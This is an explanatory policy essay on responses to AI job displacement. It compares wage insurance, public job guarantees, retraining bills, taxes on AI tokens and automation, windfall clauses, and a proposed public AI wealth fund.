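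Wage insurance would be cheap even if AI displaced many people. McKinsey thinks 11 million workers may have to change occupation. If each received $10,000 and the moves were spread over ten years, the payments would cost $11 billion a year, about 2% of Widerquist's estimate of the net cost of a basic income.

The trade programme's main weakness was its limited reach. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) finds that it missed many of the workers it was meant to help. Congress let it lapse in July 2022, and the Labor Department stopped certifying new groups of workers. Solon and Gramm (2026) argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that safety nets of this kind have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle.

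But the people the programme did reach seem to have benefited. In an earlier study, Hyman compared workers whose petitions happened to go to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. Those who got help, mainly training and longer unemployment benefits, earned about $50,000 more over ten years, which is a reason to make help easier to get.

A version for AI could easily repeat the mistake of making workers prove why they lost their jobs. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning for an "automation adjustment assistance" programme, which would start at about $700 million a year. If workers had to prove that AI took their jobs, many would fail, since even economists with national data can barely separate the effect of AI on jobs from that of interest rates. Covering every displaced worker, as the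 2005 wage insurance proposal would, avoids this problem. It would still not help graduates who cannot get a first job, because they have no earlier wage to insure.

### What a job provides besides income

Russell and colleagues cited research by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, who found in German survey data that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although little else about their lives had changed. People who retired from a job did not become more satisfied. The researchers suggested this was because society expects people of working age, but not pensioners, to work. If so, some of the misery of unemployment could fade as more people stopped working.

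An experiment in a refugee camp suggests that much of the harm of joblessness would remain even if lost income were replaced and few people had jobs. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to three groups. For about two months, one group did paid survey work, another received the same amount of money without working, and the third got neither. The work improved people's well-being substantially more than the cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue without pay. Hardly anyone in the camp had a regular job, so the workers were not just escaping the shame of being jobless while their neighbours worked. But the refugees had very little else to do, and people with more money and freedom might find good substitutes for work.

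The Marienthal job guarantee in Austria tested the effects of work in a richer country. Marienthal, part of the town of Gramatneusiedl, became famous in the 1930s when researchers described how its people sank into apathy after the textile mill closed. From October 2020, the regional employment service offered a job to everyone in the town who had been unemployed for at least a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly assigned about 60 people to start earlier or later. The early starters had more income, security, social contact and structure in their day, and they felt more valued. Their physical health did not change.

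Total unemployment in the town fell by nearly as much as long-term unemployment, so the guaranteed jobs do not seem to have taken much work from other residents. Some of the improvement in well-being could come from the higher income, because this trial, unlike the refugee trial, had no group that received the same money without a job.

In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) argues for doing this on a national scale. In the 1930s, Franklin Roosevelt created public jobs even though his aides told him that sending cheques to unemployed people could cost much less. Sperling cites evidence that people who joined one of these programmes, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. The corps also gave undernourished young men regular meals and medical care, so the work itself may not explain all of these gains.

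Edwards (2026) suggests the smaller step of letting people choose a public job instead of unemployment benefits, starting with an expanded AmeriCorps, the national service programme. She thinks the main obstacle to better long-term support is health insurance. Many Americans get theirs through an employer, and those who lose their jobs may have to pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own.

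### The bills in Congress

The bills on retraining are much more modest. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced. It would improve both federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor and official forecasts of how automation will affect each occupation. It would also order a study of rapid retraining for displaced workers, but would not pay for the retraining itself. A separate House bill would require large employers and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department.

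Better data would help, but these bills rely on employers to say when AI caused a layoff. Firms may exaggerate AI's role to impress investors or understate it to avoid bad publicity. Layoff reports would also miss jobs that firms stop filling, which seem to account for most of the shortfall in white-collar work.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed a tax credit for firms that train workers in areas such as machine learning and prompt engineering. It would cover 30% of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee a year. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, points out that firms can deduct the cost of an AI system immediately but face restrictions on deducting training. The credit would partly correct that imbalance. However, it would also pay firms for training they would have provided anyway, and it favours AI skills, which brought laid-off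 workers a smaller gain than general training did. AI skills may be worth more to people who still have a job and can use them immediately.

Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, propose a broader policy of paying employers $10,000 a year for each formal trainee in any field. This could help graduates looking for a first job, whom most of the other proposals leave out.

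### Will there be jobs to move into?

Retraining and wage insurance both assume that employers will still need people for work that AI cannot soon do. Critics doubt that displaced workers will find new kinds of work as they did in the past. A mechanical switchboard could connect calls but could not do a secretary's job, whereas a sufficiently general AI could take both the old jobs and the new ones. Bill Gates has warned that "many jobs will disappear forever". Even if some jobs survive, people have to guess which ones before they train. Longer courses make that guess riskier, and Project Quest, one of the programmes that Katz and colleagues reviewed, supports courses of one to three years.

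Raimondo replies that firms will take longer to reorganise around AI than Silicon Valley expects, and that the shortages in health care and the trades are real. This is probably right for the next few years, because much of that work is physical and many patients want a human nurse. But the open jobs do not suit displaced workers very well. Training a doctor takes about a decade. Care aides can start quickly, but they earn about $35,000 a year, so the job is a poor replacement for work as an accountant.

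When there are too few jobs, helping one person find work can make it harder for someone else to do so. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in France by varying the share of young unemployed graduates who were offered job-search help across 235 areas. Those who got the help found stable work faster, but partly by taking jobs that those without it would have found, especially where jobs were scarce. Industry-specific training could have the same effect, since it works mainly by getting people into better jobs that others might have taken.

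The evidence on whether training works in a weak labour market is mixed. Hyman and colleagues found the largest gains when employers were short of workers, but also cite a review of more than 200 evaluations in which programmes for unemployed people tended to do better when jobs were scarce. Neither result comes from an economy where demand for human work was falling permanently.

Public jobs are less vulnerable, because a government can create them even when firms are not hiring. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. With enough money, a government could do this for a long time, because many children and old people need care. But if AI could eventually do this work better and more cheaply, the jobs would exist mainly to benefit the people doing them. Nobody knows whether a job provides the same sense of purpose when everyone involved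 knows this is why it exists.

Some economists would prepare for both limited and widespread job loss. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner argue that policies that work in different scenarios would be especially valuable. Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for people whom AI displaces, and an income guarantee if joblessness becomes widespread and lasting. Wage insurance suits the first stage of such a plan because it costs little when few people lose their jobs, but it cannot replace the income guarantee because it pays nothing to people who never find another job.

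## Taxing automation and sharing AI profits

Public jobs and an income guarantee would both cost a lot, and the wage taxes that would help pay for them would shrink if AI replaced many workers. The Congressional Budget Office expects the US government to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026, compared with $404 billion in corporate taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on the economic harms of AI, thinks developed countries could lose 15% of their tax revenue in the worst case.

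### Do taxes favour machines?

Bill Gates argued in 2017 that if a robot takes over a factory worker's $50,000 job, the government should tax the robot at a similar level. In August 2026 he called for taxes on both robots and AI tokens, the small units of text or data that models process and business customers pay for. The reasoning, according to the labour law blog OnLabor, is that employers owe payroll tax on their staff but can write off the cost of a robot or an AI model as a business expense.

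Employers deduct wages too, so the write-off matters less than it seems. A firm that can get the same work from a $50,000 employee or a $50,000 AI service deducts the cost either way. But the employee also costs the firm $3,825 in Social Security and Medicare contributions. The employee's own taxes widen the gap because they raise the wage the firm has to offer.

In 2020 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective US tax rate on labour was 25.5% to 33.5%, while the rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. They calculated that the best mix of taxes, with lower taxes on labour and higher taxes on capital in general, would raise employment by about 4%. They favoured a special tax on automation only if this broader reform proved impossible. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*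 (2026), Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, suggests a token tax that starts low and rises with experience.

### The layoff trap

Martin Ford argued that automation destroys the demand firms depend on. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes a similar argument more carefully, using a model of an industry in which every firm foresees the damage and still automates too much.

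One of their numerical examples has seven firms. If a worker earns $100 and AI can do the same task for $30, replacing the worker saves $70. The worker recovers $30 of the lost wage through a new job or benefits and is $70 worse off. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. The seven firms share this loss equally, so the firm that made the layoff loses $5 and its rivals lose $30 in total. The firm therefore gains $65 from the layoff, while the industry as a whole gains only $35.

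Each additional task costs more to automate than the last. Each firm keeps automating until the next task would cost $65, although the seven firms would make the most money together if they all stopped at $35. As a result, they automate nearly twice as much as would maximize their combined profit.

Firms can't solve this problem just by recognizing it. If AI cost $80 per task, each layoff would save $20 and cost the industry $35 in sales, so the firms as a group would do best if none of them automated. But each firm would gain $15 from a layoff whatever its rivals did, so it would have a reason to break any promise to hold back. The problem is worst in industries with many competitors and disappears in a monopoly.

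A basic income leaves this incentive unchanged because people receive it whether or not they lose their jobs. Firms sell more, but the next layoff still saves a firm $70 and costs it $5. A flat tax on profits fails too, because the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it. Retraining and wage insurance help by replacing lost wages, but they solve the problem only if they replace those wages in full. A tax of $30 on each automated task would make a firm bear the full $35 loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore prefer an automation tax, with a basic income alongside it to protect living standards.

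The size of the problem depends largely on what owners do with the money they save by automating. The basic model assumes they spend none of it on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider owners who do spend some of it. With the numbers above, the problem disappears if half the savings return to the industry as sales. That share is high for one industry but more plausible for a whole economy in which owners also invest. The basic model also holds output fixed, so weaker demand lowers prices. Customers gain from lower prices, but the model's measure of welfare counts only wages and profits.

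The clearest evidence for the model would be mass layoffs together with falling profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to produce this. Their paper gives good reason to think a basic income would not slow layoffs, but it does not show that layoffs need to be slowed.

### The case against taxing machines

The standard objection to taxing automation is that taxing an input shrinks output. If a tax deters a warehouse operator from buying robots that would let it handle more parcels, there is less to share out. In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should let firms produce as efficiently as they can and redistribute through other taxes. One condition is that the government can tax different kinds of labour at different rates. Tax authorities can't fully do this in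 practice, because they know what people earn but not how easily a machine could do their work.

Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles use this gap to justify a temporary tax in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). In their model, robots replace routine workers and make other workers more productive. A robot tax narrows the wage difference between the two groups, so the government can rely less on income taxes that discourage work. This is worth some lost output while there are routine workers who chose their occupation before robots became cheap and can no longer switch. Younger people can choose other work, so the best robot tax is zero once the current routine workers retire.

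The best rate also seems to be low. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning combined a similar theory with estimates of how industrial robots had affected American wages and arrived at a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value.

Some of the assumptions behind both results may not hold for AI. Young people can avoid automation only if they can tell which work will remain. If AI keeps spreading to new occupations, each generation could train for jobs that then disappear, and the tax would have no natural end. Both papers also concern machines that widen the gap between low and high earners. AI could narrow that gap by displacing high earners such as programmers and accountants, which would weaken this argument for a tax, even as the gap between workers and owners grew.

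Another difficulty is that the same AI subscription can replace one employee and make another more productive. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) simulated 81 combinations of automation policies across thousands of possible futures. All the best combinations strongly encouraged improvements to processes that machines already handle. Sytsma suggests moderately restraining only the spread of automation to new tasks. A tax on all AI use would discourage those improvements as well as the spread to new tasks.

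### How H.R. 10044 would tax AI

Three House Democrats, Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, introduced H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, on August 6, 2026. According to a summary by PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, large AI companies would pay an annual tax of either 2% of the market value of the tokens their models process or 3% of their revenue from AI services (including certain sales to affiliated companies), whichever is higher.

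A company with tokens worth $20 billion and AI revenue of $16 billion would owe $0.48 billion, the larger of the $0.40 billion calculated from its tokens and the $0.48 billion calculated from its revenue. The token calculation would determine the tax only if the tokens were worth more than $24 billion, one and a half times the revenue. This could happen at a company that gives away much of its AI or includes it free with other products.

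These rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, and they rise when it goes higher. The bill's measure of unemployment is slightly broader than the headline rate because it also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them. The tax would fund the public jobs that Casar wants to create, and up to a fifth of the money could go to training.

Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job loss prove wrong, but AI sales could grow enormously without mass unemployment. Still, the starting rates are low. Every $100 billion of AI revenue would bring in $3 billion in tax, enough for about 50,000 jobs at $60,000 each. Replacing just 1% of federal payroll taxes would take $600 billion of AI revenue.

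In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the Office of Rep. Greg Casar also claims that the tax would save jobs by helping to cancel out the tax advantage of automating. At the starting rates, this effect would be tiny. In the layoff-trap example, where AI does $100 of work for $30, a 3% tax adds 90 cents. By comparison, the employer's payroll tax on the worker is $7.65, and removing the incentive to automate too much would take a $30 tax.

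Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings, whom Leddy quotes in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, think an AI tax would do much less than its supporters hope. They would rather reform how capital is taxed in general. One large gap in the current system, according to the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, is that someone whose AI shares gain billions of dollars in value owes no income tax on the gain until they sell. Broader taxes on capital would reach companies that profit from using AI as well as those that sell it. But Congress has long resisted such taxes, and a narrow tax on a few unpopular companies may be easier to pass.

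### Definition, avoidance and relocation

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who runs the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, doubts that anyone can say what counts as one robot or one token. Casar answers that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. Those counts work for tokens that companies sell, but a token is not a standard unit, because models divide the same sentence differently and their prices vary widely.

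During his campaign for governor of California, Tom Steyer proposed charging a fraction of a cent per unit of data. A flat charge would fall most heavily on the cheapest models. H.R. 10044 mostly avoids this problem by taxing the tokens' value, but when a company runs a model for its own use, the tokens have no sale price, so the tax authority has to estimate their value.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to tax because there may be no seller. Under the bill, the company that runs such a model pays the tax if it uses the model to cut workforce costs. Applying this rule, like applying the bills on reporting layoffs, requires knowing why a firm employs fewer people. At a tax rate of 3%, few companies would switch to an open model just to avoid the tax, but more would if rising unemployment pushed the tax rate up.

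The risk of relocation depends on what the government taxes. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would raise money from AI infrastructure and expressly avoids taxing AI use. Representative Andrea Salinas proposes a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. Electricity is easy to measure, but companies could avoid the tax by building new data centres abroad. The Tax Foundation, which generally favours lower taxes, makes this objection to Warner's bill.

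A tax on sales to American customers would apply wherever the data centre was, although Rajan notes that payments to foreign AI providers are harder to track. American firms could still avoid the tax by moving work abroad, for example by running customer service from a country with no such tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or border charges similar to those used for carbon.

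### The windfall clause

A windfall clause needs no legislation. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed setting the threshold for donations as a share of world output. An earlier paper with the same title (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) gives illustrative rates that work like income tax bands.

| Part of yearly profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part donated |
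|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). In total it owes $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. Today, with world output at roughly $120 trillion, a company with a profit of $150 billion would owe $300 million.

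O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that taxation might be better overall. But a clause requires companies to agree rather than political majorities, and it can send money to people in any country. They argue that American company law allows directors to sign one, because courts judge a donation by its expected cost at the time. They put that cost at about $650 million, assuming a 1% chance of the windfall in the example. At a 20% chance, it would be about $13 billion. The clause becomes harder to justify to shareholders as the windfall becomes more likely, so the best time for companies to sign was years ago.

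AI companies may themselves benefit from signing a windfall clause, which commits them to share extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models companies racing to build powerful AI. Sharing the profits makes the prize for winning smaller, so companies have less reason to neglect safety. If no company is clearly ahead, there is often a clause that makes all of them better off on average. This result is theoretical, and no major AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause.

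The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's 2019 limit on investors' returns, set at 100 times their investment for the first investors. Returns above the limit were to go to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The company dropped the limit when it restructured in 2025 and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of its shares instead. The nonprofit may benefit from the change, but this shows that a company can renegotiate a promise once large profits look likely.

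Even a signed contract might be hard to enforce. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that courts lack a satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks its promise. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that a company could avoid triggering the clause by paying dividends first, and recommends duties of good faith and explicit bans on such behaviour. O'Keefe and colleagues would make the organisation that distributes the money a party to the contract so that it has standing to sue. The contract could also require the company to pay the legal costs. These measures would help against loopholes, but O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a clause probably cannot stop a company that deliberately ignores its obligations.

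### Public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders would take shares in AI companies now instead of waiting for profits. In June 2026 he proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Fortune, 2026). The text of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* is broader, covering any company that earns more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. Each company would issue as many new shares as it already has and give them to a public fund, leaving the existing owners with half. The tax would also apply to shares issued later, so it is not strictly a one-time levy. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate their AI operations within 90 days.

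*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) describes a bill that would allow Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for every American, though Congress could spend it on health care or housing instead. Politicians could also reduce the payments, as in Alaska.

It is unclear where the cash would come from. The bill would not require the fund to sell shares, and many AI companies reinvest their money instead of paying dividends. If dividends averaged 1% of the shares' value, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $200 per person. It could sell shares to pay more, but the public would then own less of the companies.

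Ownership would also bring control, which neither a tax nor a windfall clause provides. A commission of seven presidential appointees would vote the fund's shares and choose directors, who could put workers' welfare and public safety ahead of profit. These directors could oppose layoffs or slow the release of a new model, but doing so might reduce the income the fund was meant to share. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competing companies, but its seven members would still control half the votes in every large American AI company.

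Critics quoted by The Center Square say the plan would put American companies at a disadvantage and push AI work abroad. Sanders's plan partly guards against such moves. A company that moved its legal home abroad would usually still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half the stock, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. But the rules could not stop investors from funding a new company elsewhere, and losing half their stake would give them a strong reason to do so. Sanders cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for public wealth funds, but supporting such a fund is a much smaller commitment than giving up half the company.

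### If profits are small, huge or moved abroad

| | Tax on AI sales | Windfall clause | Public ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small profits | Raises money from the start | Pays nothing | Pays little, but the shares may still be valuable |
| Huge profits | Grows with sales, not profits | Pays a large sum that can go to any country | Gives the public half of what shareholders receive |
| Profits moved abroad | Still covers American customers if officials can trace the payments | Still applies on paper, but is harder to enforce | Keeps existing shares, but misses new foreign companies |

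The company with $16 billion in revenue would owe $0.48 billion under H.R. 10044 even if it made a loss. A windfall clause would raise nothing, and the fund would probably receive no dividends. For the company with a $5 trillion profit, the tax would be the smallest of the three. If its sales were $10 trillion, a 3% tax would raise $300 billion and the windfall clause $488 billion, while half the shares would carry a claim on $2.5 trillion of pre-tax profit.

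The tax is therefore the most dependable source of money for the next few years, and ownership is worth the most if AI companies come to dominate the economy. Neither American bill would do much for people in countries without a major AI company. Those countries could tax their residents' use of AI, but they would have no share in the fund, and for now no company has made a promise they could rely on.
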